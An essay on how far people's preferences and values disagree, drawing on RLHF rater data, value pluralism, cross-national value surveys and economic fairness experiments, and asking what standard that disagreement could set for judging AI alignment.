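# How much people's preferences disagree, and what that means for judging AI alignment

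## Preferences, interests and four ways to use disagreement as a benchmark

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts as it should by human standards. What "should" means is in dispute, partly because people want different things from the same system. For example, a user's mother has dementia and keeps asking when her husband will be home. He died in March, and the user asks a chatbot what to tell her. The chatbot could suggest (A) telling her gently, every time she asks, that he has died, (B) talking with her about him and avoiding saying where he is, or (C) saying that he is at work and will be back later. The chatbot has to reply, and reasonable people could defend any of these three answers.

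Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to build a system that reliably follows given values, and a normative part, which values to give it. Disagreement among people bears mainly on the normative part. Researchers can measure how much people disagree, but it is harder to determine whether that amount provides a standard for judging an AI system. The answer depends on what people disagree about.

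### Preference, interest and value

A person has a preference when they rank one option above another, whether they state the ranking or show it in a choice. An interest is what is good for a person, which may differ from what they prefer, as it does for a smoker who wants a cigarette. A value is a general standard, such as honesty or loyalty, that a person uses to judge many options. The user with the dementia question might prefer C tonight because it is late and C is quick. The same user might also have an interest in not dreading every visit, and might value honesty, which counts against C. A chatbot that served one of these could easily fail the others.

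Gabriel takes the distinctions further and asks what an AI system should follow. He has three objections to revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour. People prefer things that harm them, through addiction or ignorance. They have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. They also adapt to what they have, and Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's point that someone who has had a life of misfortune may be reconciled to very little. Following people's interests instead reduces the first problem, and Gabriel thinks people disagree about the core of well-being only within a fairly narrow range. But theft can be in a person's interest and still be wrong. He concludes that an AI system should follow values, or more exactly people's beliefs about value, since in practice it has to follow some set of beliefs whether or not moral facts underlie them.

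Values are hard to infer from preferences. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and who all happen to be family doctors. Her choices could equally reflect a wish to have a say in her treatment or a liking for family doctors. In a test built from cases like this, the researchers showed language models up to 40 choices in which a value and a surface feature always went together, then asked them to predict a choice between one option with the value and another with the surface feature. Nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Later models may well do better, but the choices themselves were ambiguous and would be ambiguous to a human observer too.

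### How human feedback trains an AI system

Much of the evidence on disagreement about AI answers comes from the way companies train chatbots. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. First, raters, the people who compare or score AI answers for training or testing, see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that learns from the raters' choices how to score answers. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high scores.

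The link between choices and scores is usually a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives in this form:

$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\big(R(q,a) - R(q,b)\big)$$

Here q is the request, a and b are the two answers, R is the score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a rater picks a is 50%. If a scores one point higher than b, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the predicted chances to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula includes the request and the answers but has no term for the rater.

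Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the procedure rests on three assumptions: that each rater has a preference, that the comparison captures it, and that combining the choices of raters who disagree recovers a true signal. They question the first two, whereas earlier critics had mostly questioned the third.

### Where apparent disagreement comes from

When two raters pick different answers, the dataset usually doesn't record why. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two replies to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to stored details about them and one without. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, they preferred the reply with personal details in 38.7% of comparisons and the reply without in 41.9%, and rated the rest about equal. The split is nearly even, but the percentages don't show whether people differ over privacy, over what makes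 a good answer, or only in the questions they happened to have asked.

At least four things can produce such a split. One is a difference in values. Two raters may agree on every fact about the mother's condition and still disagree because one thinks nobody should lie to a parent and the other thinks it matters more to spare a frightened woman. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters' moral values influence their judgments of offensive language more than their geographic or cultural background does. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing of AI for mental health, traces disagreement among experts to their differing normative frameworks rather than to demographics.

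Other disagreements are about facts. Suppose two raters both want to cause the mother as little distress as possible. One believes that each time she is told of the death, she will hear it as news and grieve again. The other believes that evasions agitate her because she senses that something is wrong. A good study of dementia patients could lead these two to agree, but it would not settle the disagreement between the pair who differ over lying. Gabriel recalls David Hume's view that a person can have full information, reason soundly about means, and still hold any ends.

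People can also share their values and their facts and still have conflicting interests. The user and her brother agree that children should split the care of a parent fairly, but each gains if the other takes the weekends, so they hope for different rotas when they ask the chatbot to draft one. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment on an issue as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population hold incompatible goals. If ten people are split evenly between two incompatible goals, 25 of the 45 possible pairs conflict, and the score is 0.56. In a large population spread evenly over k mutually incompatible goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k. An AI system counts as one more member of the population. The measure takes goals as given, so the score is the same whether they conflict because of values, facts or interests.

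Lastly, there is rater noise, which is variation in one person's answers to the same question rather than lasting differences between people. Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back three days later and repeated some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They took the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), where chance would give about half. They were more consistent when they had first called one reply much better (34 of 46) than when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29). Ten people is a small sample. Xu and Jurgens report a more reliable figure from Abercrombie and colleagues, who found raters inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

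Ghafouri and colleagues think noise often doesn't average out over many raters. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers, as if they had no opinion to report. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from AI feedback data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had only added noise that averaged out, removing them would have left the averages roughly unchanged. But inconsistent raters may also hold different views from the rest, in which case removing them discards real preferences along with the noise.

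One kind of apparent disagreement fits none of these descriptions well. Raters asked which answer is more "helpful" may be answering different questions, because one looks for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeating the comparison won't expose this, since each rater may answer consistently.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) treats differences between raters as expressions of the plurality of human values, which developers lose when they discard those differences as errors. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) suggests that disagreement in real feedback data has more mixed causes. Its taxonomy, based on 100 sampled disagreements from each of two datasets, includes the layout of the answer, personal taste, and whether and how the AI system should refuse a request. Plural values are a plausible explanation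 for disagreements over refusals, but they seem an unlikely one for disagreements over layout.

### Value pluralism, within one person and between people

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values and that no single value underlies them all, even for one person. Its best-known defender is the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he defined it against "monism", the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin rejected all three claims, the last most forcefully. He thought liberty could conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, even when people understood both values correctly. He also thought that no general rule always puts one value ahead of another. Some values, he held, are incommensurable,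 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains as having no common measure to which they reduce.

Monists can accept, as almost everyone does, that many different things are valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) frames the question as whether something more basic, such as well-being, explains why they all are. Monism is simpler and makes comparison easy, while pluralists must explain how anyone weighs honesty against kindness without a common scale. The pluralists' best evidence is regret. A daughter who lies out of kindness, saying that her father or father-in-law is at work, may be right to do so and may still reasonably regret the lie. If honesty and kindness were only amounts of the same thing, she would have chosen more of it over less, and it is hard to see what she would regret.

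Moral pluralism, unlike relativism, holds that there are rational limits on what can count as a moral value (Weinstock 1998, *Moral pluralism*). It also holds that two people can rank honesty and kindness differently without either being wrong. This is different from claiming that people do disagree, since pluralists might all happen to strike the same balance, and even monists could argue about what makes people happy. Berlin, in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, gives an example close to the dementia case, in which one person believes in telling the truth no matter what and another thinks the truth is sometimes too painful and too destructive.

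Berlin added that values may clash "within the breast of a single individual". Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, analyze how this affects preference data. Their example is a runaway trolley that will hit either a thousand strangers or your mother. Someone who cares about both saving the most people and protecting family has strong reasons on each side and may have no settled answer. Someone choosing whether the trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no answer either, because they have no reason to care. A forced choice records both responses as ordinary preferences. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Some apparent rater noise may therefore come from people who are torn between their own values.

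Preference data can look the same whether individuals are torn or the public is divided. If everyone in a large crowd is evenly torn between two answers and picks on a whim, the agreement rate (the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same option) will be about half. It would be about the same if half the crowd firmly favored one answer and half firmly favored the other. Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases, because people with firm views give the same answer each time. The cases also differ morally, because a torn person can decide without overruling anyone else, while a divided public has to settle whose view prevails.

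### One hundred people and four standards

To compare the ways of turning disagreement into a standard, this section uses an invented population of 100 people who rank three answers to the dementia case. Answer A tells the mother the truth, B talks around it, and C lies. From best to worst, 55 people rank the answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. Every ranking is stable, so there is no rater noise. The rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels.

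Suppose a company announces that its chatbot agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The claim sounds like praise, but what it is worth depends on which of four standards the company has in mind:

- A ceiling is the highest score that any single set of answers could reach in a test against people who disagree. A tester needs it to know how much of a shortfall to blame on the AI system and how much on the division among the people.
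- A best compromise is the option that scores highest for the whole group under a stated aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. Different rules can pick different winners, so anyone who uses this standard has to defend a rule.
- Distribution matching means giving each answer as often as the population would give or choose it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) pursues a related aim for automated raters, calibrating them to the spread of people's preferences instead of a single correct verdict.
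- A tolerance is the amount by which an AI's values could differ from a person's and still be no worse for that person than another human's values. It concerns what would happen to people if the AI acted on its values, which a score on a test need not reveal.

One can also hold that disagreement sets no standard at all. Gabriel supplies the main premise, the distinction between facts and values. Studying what people do or believe can't by itself show what ought to be done, since people could be mistaken. If most people in a town approve of slavery, an AI system is no better for agreeing with the majority, or for approving of slavery exactly as often as the townspeople do. Gabriel still looks for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, so he treats disagreement as a condition that any acceptable answer has to cope with. Anyone who wants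 one of the four standards to say how an AI system ought to behave must also add a moral premise to the numbers, for instance that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, or that nobody should fare worse under an AI's values than under a neighbour's.

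## Surveys of values within and between countries

Each of these standards requires a measure of how much people disagree. The broadest measures come from surveys of the public that use the same questions in dozens of countries. Broad values rank in a similar order in most countries, and most of the variation in answers is between people in the same country. Neither finding means people would agree about what to tell the mother with dementia.

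### A shared order of values

Shalom Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* identifies ten broad values that he thinks people in all cultures recognize, and describes how they conflict. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) examines how similarly countries rank the ten. Respondents rated 56 or 57 specific values, such as honesty or wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The study used representative or nearly representative samples of adults from 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 countries and about 19,000 college students from 54.

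On average, adults in the 13 countries rated benevolence (qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and loyalty toward people one is close to) highest. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (equality and social justice, including for strangers) tied for second. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition followed in that order, and power, which includes wealth, came last. Teachers and students gave nearly the same order, except that students put achievement fourth.

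Schwartz and Bardi checked whether these averages represented the individual countries by correlating each country's ten ratings with the average ratings of the other countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 countries, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

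African samples matched the common order less closely, with a mean correlation of 0.80 for teachers in five countries and 0.73 for students in six. Black African respondents on average rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. The African samples correlated above 0.9 with one another, so they seem to share a different order and not just to have answered carelessly. The 13-country set couldn't have shown this, because its only African sample consisted of employed white South Africans, who matched the common order more closely than any other group.

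Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that the common order of values reflects what societies need. Groups fall apart unless people who depend on each other cooperate, so parents and teachers everywhere instill helpfulness and loyalty early. Groups also need people to work and solve problems, which favors self-direction, and they have to allow some self-interest. If this is right, the surveys partly record which values adults everywhere praise to children.

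Two countries' value rankings can correlate at about 0.9 and still differ a lot. Suppose two countries agree on the top three values and the bottom three but put the middle four in opposite orders. One ranks them security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, and the other ranks them hedonism, achievement, conformity, security. These would be quite different places to live, yet their full rankings would correlate at 0.88. Schwartz and Bardi's median rank correlations were 0.91 for the 13 countries, 0.88 for teachers and 0.82 for students. They also found that teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93 but differed significantly on eight of the ten values.

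Averages can also hide how much people within a population disagree. Suppose two towns each have the population from the dementia example, in which 55 of every 100 people rank the answers A, B, C (truth, talking around it, lie) and 45 rank them B, C, A. In both towns the average ranks are 1.55 for B, 1.90 for A and 2.55 for C, so the towns' averages correlate perfectly. But both towns are deeply divided, and no resident holds the average order, B, A, C. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) argues that comparing cultures through their average individuals is not accurate enough as measurement. Finding out how much individuals disagree requires looking at the spread of answers around the averages.

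### How much of the variation lies between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets with different questionnaires to examine how much values vary between countries and how much people within a country share them. One dataset covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two covered representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity showed the pattern expected of a value that people share within countries but that differs between them. Conformity was also the value that set the African samples apart in the earlier study.

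Studies like this one split the variance of people's answers, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean, into two parts. The between-country variance, B, is the variance of the country averages around that mean. The within-country variance, W, is the variance of answers within each country, averaged across countries. The between-country share, s, is B/(B + W).

When two people come from the same country, the country part cancels out of the gap between them, and the average squared gap is 2W. When they come from different countries, the country parts differ too, and with many countries the average squared gap is very close to 2W + 2B. Taking square roots to get back to the original scale gives

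$$\frac{\text{typical gap between compatriots}}{\text{typical gap across countries}} = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{2W+2B}} = \sqrt{1-s}$$

where "typical" means root-mean-square. If 10% of the variance lies between countries, the ratio is √0.9, or about 0.95. The typical gap between two compatriots is then only about 5% smaller than the gap between two people from different countries. If answers follow bell curves, a random pair of compatriots will be closer together than a random pair from two countries about 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

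Ten percent is a realistic figure for many traits. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed interviews with 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90% of the world's population. The interviews were part of the 2012 Gallup World Poll, with a median of 1,000 people per country. Twelve questions measured six traits: patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favors) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment, even at a cost). To measure patience, for example, the survey had respondents make five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. The size of the delayed payment depended on the previous choice, to narrow down the amount that would make waiting worthwhile. Respondents also rated their own willingness to wait on an 11-point scale.

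The between-country shares ran from 7.0% for negative reciprocity to 13.5% for patience. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, found a wider range by covering more topics. They used answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of social and moral attitudes. They computed the between-country share for each of 243 questions, then averaged the shares by topic. The last column of the table below applies the formula to a question with the share shown in that row.

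| Trait or topic | Source | Between-country share | How much smaller the typical gap is between compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reciprocity | Falk and colleagues | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| Trust | Falk and colleagues | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Risk taking | Falk and colleagues | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Science and technology | Palikot and colleagues | 9% | 5% |
| Positive reciprocity | Falk and colleagues | 12.0% | 6.2% |
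| Altruism | Falk and colleagues | 12.3% | 6.4% |
| Patience | Falk and colleagues | 13.5% | 7.0% |
| Migration | Palikot and colleagues | 17% | 9% |
| Religion | Palikot and colleagues | 26% | 14% |
| Sexuality | Palikot and colleagues | 31% | 17% |

Even for sexuality, where countries differ most, over two-thirds of the variance is between people in the same country. The same formula gives the gain from adapting an AI system to national averages. If the system moved from the world average to the average of the user's country, its typical distance from the user would shrink by the percentage in the last column, which is small for most of these topics.

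Countries can differ in real ways even if only a small share of the variation in preferences lies between them. Falk and colleagues compared all 2,850 pairs of countries on each trait and found that between 78% and 83% of the differences were significant at the 1% level. But with 1,000 people per country, a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough to be significant, and two bell curves separated by that gap overlap by about 95%. The gap between whole regions can be much larger. On patience, the United States, Canada and Australia together average 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean, while South America averages 0.21 below it. If both groups follow bell curves with the typical within-country spread, the curves still overlap by about 61%, and a randomly chosen South American would be more patient than a randomly chosen person from the other group nearly one time in four.

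Each share also describes only one question. Countries that differ slightly on each of many questions can differ clearly on the whole set. With 100 unrelated questions, each with a 10% share, a random pair of compatriots would be closer overall than a random pair from two countries about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a single question. The typical gap between compatriots would still be only 5% smaller than the gap between people from two countries, but the difference would show up more consistently across pairs. Answers to real survey questions are correlated, so combining them is likely to add less than this example suggests.

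The inconsistency in people's answers described in the last section is noise, and it counts as variation within countries because it almost disappears from an average over 1,000 people. The published shares therefore probably understate how much nationality matters to people's lasting views. Suppose that 10% of the variance in answers lies between countries and that a quarter of all the variance is noise. Lasting differences between people then make up 75% of the variance, and countries account for 10/75 of these, or about 13%. Correcting for a plausible amount of noise would not reverse the conclusion, though.

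### Agreement on values, conflict over cases

These surveys seem to show that people broadly agree on what matters, but people who agree on abstract values can still disagree about what to do. In the dementia example, someone who would always tell the mother the truth and someone who would lie to comfort her could both put benevolence first, because Schwartz and Bardi count honesty, helpfulness, forgiveness, loyalty and responsibility all as benevolence. A survey of the ten broad values would not record this disagreement.

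Even a finer list of values would miss many disagreements. Two people could both rank honesty above comfort and still disagree about whether a small lie is acceptable when it spares someone a lot of grief. A ranking shows which of two values comes first, but not how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Most actual decisions depend on that tradeoff, including a chatbot's decision when it has to produce one reply.

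*Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) reports that people found divorce easier to justify if they cared more about self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and harder if they cared more about tradition and conformity. Divorce was also more acceptable, and more common, in countries that emphasize autonomy, and personal values had a stronger effect in those countries. This suggests that the same difference in values between two people can produce more open disagreement in one country than in another.

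*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a more detailed survey, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies judged 150 everyday norms, the unwritten rules about which behaviour is appropriate in which situation. A society can be more permissive than another in general, only about certain behaviours, or only about certain behaviours in certain situations. A question about the importance of conformity could detect the first kind of difference but would probably miss the last.

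National averages have also moved apart on some concrete questions. The World Values Survey asked 40 value questions in each of its seven rounds between 1981 and 2022, and in the 76 countries that took part at least twice, the averages spread out on 27 of them. The spread grew most on questions of tolerance, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable, where it grew by 141%. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The spreading slowed in the later rounds. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others.

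This is consistent with the common order of values that Schwartz and Bardi found. Australians and Pakistanis could both still put benevolence first while their views on divorce and obedience grow further apart. But an AI system encounters people's values mostly in requests about particular situations, where the common order gives little guidance.

### Response styles, translation and the choice of questions

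Some of the agreement and disagreement could come from how the surveys work. People in one country may tend to use the high end of every scale, a response style that would make them seem to value everything more than people elsewhere. Schwartz and Bardi therefore shifted each sample's ratings to the same overall average before comparing them, which leaves only the relative importance of the values. They also worried that respondents might pay lip service to values such as honesty. They cite studies from some twenty countries and territories in which answers to the questionnaire predicted behaviour, including voting, choice of occupation and environmental behaviour, and evidence from Finland and Israel that wanting to look good did not distort the ratings. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect more than lip service, but it doesn't show that people act on their values as much as they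 claim.

A reference-group effect is harder to remove. People asked how patient they are may compare themselves with their neighbours, so ordinary people in a very patient country and in an impatient one both give middling answers. The real difference between the countries then does not appear in the data. Fischer and Schwartz report that neither this effect nor response styles explain their results on values.

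Self-ratings may also hide differences between countries in other traits that Falk and colleagues measured. Their measures of trust and negative reciprocity consist entirely of self-ratings, and these two traits have the lowest between-country shares. The other four measures combine self-ratings with hypothetical choices involving sums of money or gifts of a stated value, which leave people less room to compare themselves with their neighbours. Among those four, the between-country share rises with the weight given to the hypothetical choice, from 9.0% for risk taking (a weight of 47%) to 13.5% for patience (71%). A reference-group effect would produce this pattern, but a fault in the money questions could too, for example if people who live with high inflation ignored the instruction to assume that prices would stay the same. With only six traits, the pattern could also be a coincidence.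 If self-ratings do hide differences between countries, the lowest shares in the table are too low.

Poor translation is more likely to create false differences than false agreement, because errors in different languages would have to match to produce the same order everywhere. Schwartz and Bardi used 39 language versions, and translators checked each one by translating it back into the original language. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* relied less on words by using a survey with pictures. Among the 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 who completed it, the order of values common among adults had already taken shape. The children came from only four European countries, the United States and New Zealand, so this is stronger evidence that the wording of the adult surveys was sound than that the order is universal.

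Schwartz and Bardi accept that rating abstract values on a numerical scale, without context, does not suit everyone. In six of their samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not clearly separate all ten values. Schwartz and Bardi think unreliable answers partly explain why these samples fit the common order poorly.

The choice of questions seems to me­asure up as the most serious problem.

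Schwartz and Bardi split the items for each value in half at random twenty times and compared the importance scores from the two halves. The correlation averaged 0.82, after a correction for the shorter questionnaires. They take this as evidence that the order of the values hardly depends on the items. But the correlation between a typical country and the rest of the world is higher, at about 0.9, so changing the items may alter the ratings at least as much as changing the country does.

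Questions that appear to measure the same trait can also give nearly unrelated results. Falk and colleagues compared their measures with similar ones in the World Values Survey. Across 60 countries, their measure of patience had a correlation of only 0.09 with the share of people who thought children should learn thrift. Across 35 countries, the two measures of altruism had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation for trust was higher, at 0.49. Small changes in wording also mattered. In a pilot, a question about punishing unfair behaviour confused some respondents because it didn't specify who had been treated unfairly, so the researchers split it into separate questions about unfairness to the respondent and unfairness to someone else.

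The choice of countries has a similar effect. Palikot and colleagues added data from the European Values Study, which brought the total to 88 countries and about 147,000 people but gave Europe much more weight. The resulting between-country shares correlated at only 0.60 with those from the original 59 countries. A question that divides the world's countries sharply may divide a mostly European sample much less, or the other way round.

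## Experiments with real money and forced moral choices

Survey respondents have no money at stake and never have to act on their answers. Economists address this by paying people according to their choices. They also control what participants know, so a well-designed experiment can remove some sources of disagreement to measure another.

### Dividing money with a stranger

In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied how much it cost to be generous. They had 176 students from economics courses divide 40 to 100 tokens under eight different budgets, or eleven for the last 34 students. A token could be worth more points to the student who kept it or to the stranger who received it. Each point was worth ten cents, and the researchers paid out one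 randomly chosen decision per student, so any decision could count.

Two of the budgets, each with 40 tokens, show why the variation matters. The table gives the payoffs to the student and the stranger.

| What the student wants | Kept tokens worth 3 points, passed tokens 1 | Kept tokens worth 1 point, passed tokens 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The most for themselves | Keeps all: $12 and $0 | Keeps all: $4 and $0 |
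| Equal payoffs | Keeps 10: $3 and $3 | Keeps 30: $3 and $3 |
| The largest total | Keeps all: $12 and $0 | Keeps none: $0 and $12 |

Under the first budget, a selfish student and one who wants the largest total make the same choice. Only the second budget separates them.

Across all their budgets, 23% of the students were perfectly selfish, 14% always equalized payoffs, and 6% always gave the tokens to whoever would get more money from them. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these three patterns, which brought the shares to 47% selfish, 30% equalizing and 22% giving to whoever would get more. When a token was worth the same to both people, students gave away 23% of the money on average, but this average describes few of them well.

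The students were also consistent. Someone contradicts themselves if they choose division B when A would have left money over, and elsewhere choose A when B was affordable. No stable ranking in which more money is better can explain both choices. Only 18 of the 176 students contradicted themselves, and only three did so seriously. People choosing at random would have contradicted themselves 78% of the time with eight budgets and 95% with eleven. *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game* repeated the eleven-budget version in Japan, where 85% of 78 participants had no contradictions with small stakes and 81% of 58 had none with large stakes. Among Andreoni and Miller's students who faced eleven budgets, 85% also had none.

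These results are more encouraging than the evidence on raters who change their answers, but the test is also more forgiving, because a student can waver a little from one budget to the next without contradicting themselves. The results show that people had real preferences while they were choosing, but each session lasted only about an hour, so the results don't show how long those preferences last.

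A dictator who can only give cannot show a wish to reduce a richer person's payoff. Andreoni and Miller tested for this wish in their last session. In one task, a student held 10 tokens, a stranger held 130, and the student chose how much each token would be worth, up to ten cents. At ten cents, the student got $1 and the stranger got $13. At six cents, they got $0.60 and $7.80. Eight of the 34 students chose less than the full value in at least one such task, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the stranger.

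In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) gave 1,731 people, broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland, equal opportunity to act on this motive. Participants completed 12 tasks, each with seven ways to divide points with a stranger. In some tasks they could give up points to raise the stranger's payoff, and in others to lower it. The researchers again paid out one randomly chosen decision. In a typical task, an equal split gave each person about 19 Swiss francs.

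An algorithm then grouped people whose 12 choices were similar, which produced three groups. Inequality-averse people paid to help strangers who were worse off and to reduce the payoffs of strangers who were better off. Altruistic people paid to help strangers but not to reduce their payoffs. Selfish people mostly took as much as they could.

| Sample | Inequality-averse | Altruistic | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
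| 467 people in 2017 | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| The same 467 people in 2020 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| 348 other people in 2017 | 54% | 30% | 17% |
| 916 other people in 2020 | 46% | 30% | 24% |

Allowing a fourth group added almost nothing. In three samples the fourth group contained under 2% of people, and in the last it split the inequality-averse group in two. A person's group, out of the three, also predicted their choices in new tasks about as well as a model fitted to that person alone, with both right around 70% of the time. People's attitudes to sharing money therefore differ mainly in a few large ways.

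Fehr and colleagues call the shares strikingly stable, which is true of the groups' ranking by size, but the number of selfish people among the 467 rose from 46 to 75 in three years. Similar group sizes also don't show that the same people stayed in each group.

The results depend on who takes part, and for decades much of the evidence on how selfish people are came from students. Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024), in *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools*, found the inequality-averse group in the general population but not among students, who were either altruistic or selfish. This may partly explain why nearly half of Andreoni and Miller's students leaned toward selfishness, though the tasks differed too.

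### Two people and the same $100

Suppose two people each want to keep all of the same $100. Andreoni and Miller would put them in the same group, since both rank "I get $100" first. Their preferences have the same form, but no division can satisfy both. If one of them instead met a person who would rather give everything away, their preferences would be opposite in form, but they would agree on who should get the money.

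Agreeing about fairness doesn't remove the conflict either. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, describe a person's choice as a tradeoff between money and fairness. When moving money between people costs nothing, their formula reduces to

$$V(y) = y - \beta\,\frac{(y-m)^2}{2X}$$

Here X is the total amount, y is what the person keeps, m is what they think is fair to keep, and β is how much they care about fairness. V is highest when y = m + X/β, unless that exceeds the total, in which case the person keeps everything. If two people dividing $100 both think $50 is fair and both have a β of 4, each would want to keep $50 + $25 = $75. Together they want $150, even though they agree on the facts, on what is fair and on how much fairness matters. With a β of 20, each would still want to keep $55.

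Norwegian 15-year-olds behaved much like this in an experiment that Almås and colleagues describe. Each teenager in a pair had earned 50 kroner, and each decided how to divide the combined 100. Because their earnings were equal, an equal split was fair by any of the usual standards. On average they gave the other person less than half, but closer to half than to nothing. Teenagers from poorer families were no more or less selfish than the rest, but their views of fairness differed. They were more likely to split other people's unequal earnings equally.

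This distinction affects what it would mean to give an AI system human preferences. A system that copied the form of a selfish person's preferences would want the $100 for itself. To serve that person, it would have to want *them* to have the money, which would mean siding with them against the other claimant.

### Spectators who divide other people's earnings

Researchers use a spectator design to separate people's views of fairness from their self-interest. A neutral spectator divides money that two other people have earned and keeps none of it. Spectators learn why the two people's earnings were unequal, so they have little reason to disagree about the facts. If they still divide the money differently, they probably disagree about what is fair.

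Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, ran such an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries as spectators. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, two real workers did a small job online and one of them received a $6 bonus. In one condition, a lottery decided who got the bonus, and in another, it went to the more productive worker. Spectators could leave the $6 and $0 unchanged, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give both workers $3. In a third condition, a lottery picked the winner, but half of any money taken from the winner was lost, so an equal split left each worker with $2. Each spectator faced one condition and made one decision.

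The researchers measured the remaining inequality by dividing the difference between the two incomes by their sum, which gives 1 if one worker gets everything and 0 if both get the same. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that this averaged 0.37 when luck decided who got the bonus, 0.68 when productivity did, and 0.42 when luck did but redistribution was costly. People therefore cared far more about whether the winner had earned the bonus than about whether equalizing would waste money.

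These averages combine three views of fairness. Egalitarians would equalize in every case, meritocrats would accept inequality that comes from productivity but not from luck, and libertarians would accept both kinds. A single decision can't always show which view a spectator holds, because both meritocrats and libertarians would leave a productive worker with more. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues therefore estimate the shares by comparing groups. Suppose 75% of spectators in one group leave some inequality when it reflects productivity, and 45% in another do so when it reflects luck. Then 25% are egalitarians, 45% are libertarians, and the remaining 30% are meritocrats. This assumes that nobody would accept inequality from luck but not from productivity.

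Il Sole 24 Ore puts the worldwide shares at about 50% meritocrats, 30% egalitarians and just under 20% libertarians. These shares are hard to reconcile with the newspaper's own averages. Since the inequality measure can't exceed 1, an average of 0.37 for luck means at least 37% of spectators left some inequality in place. The 2022 method would count all of them as libertarians. The newspaper may be using a narrower definition.

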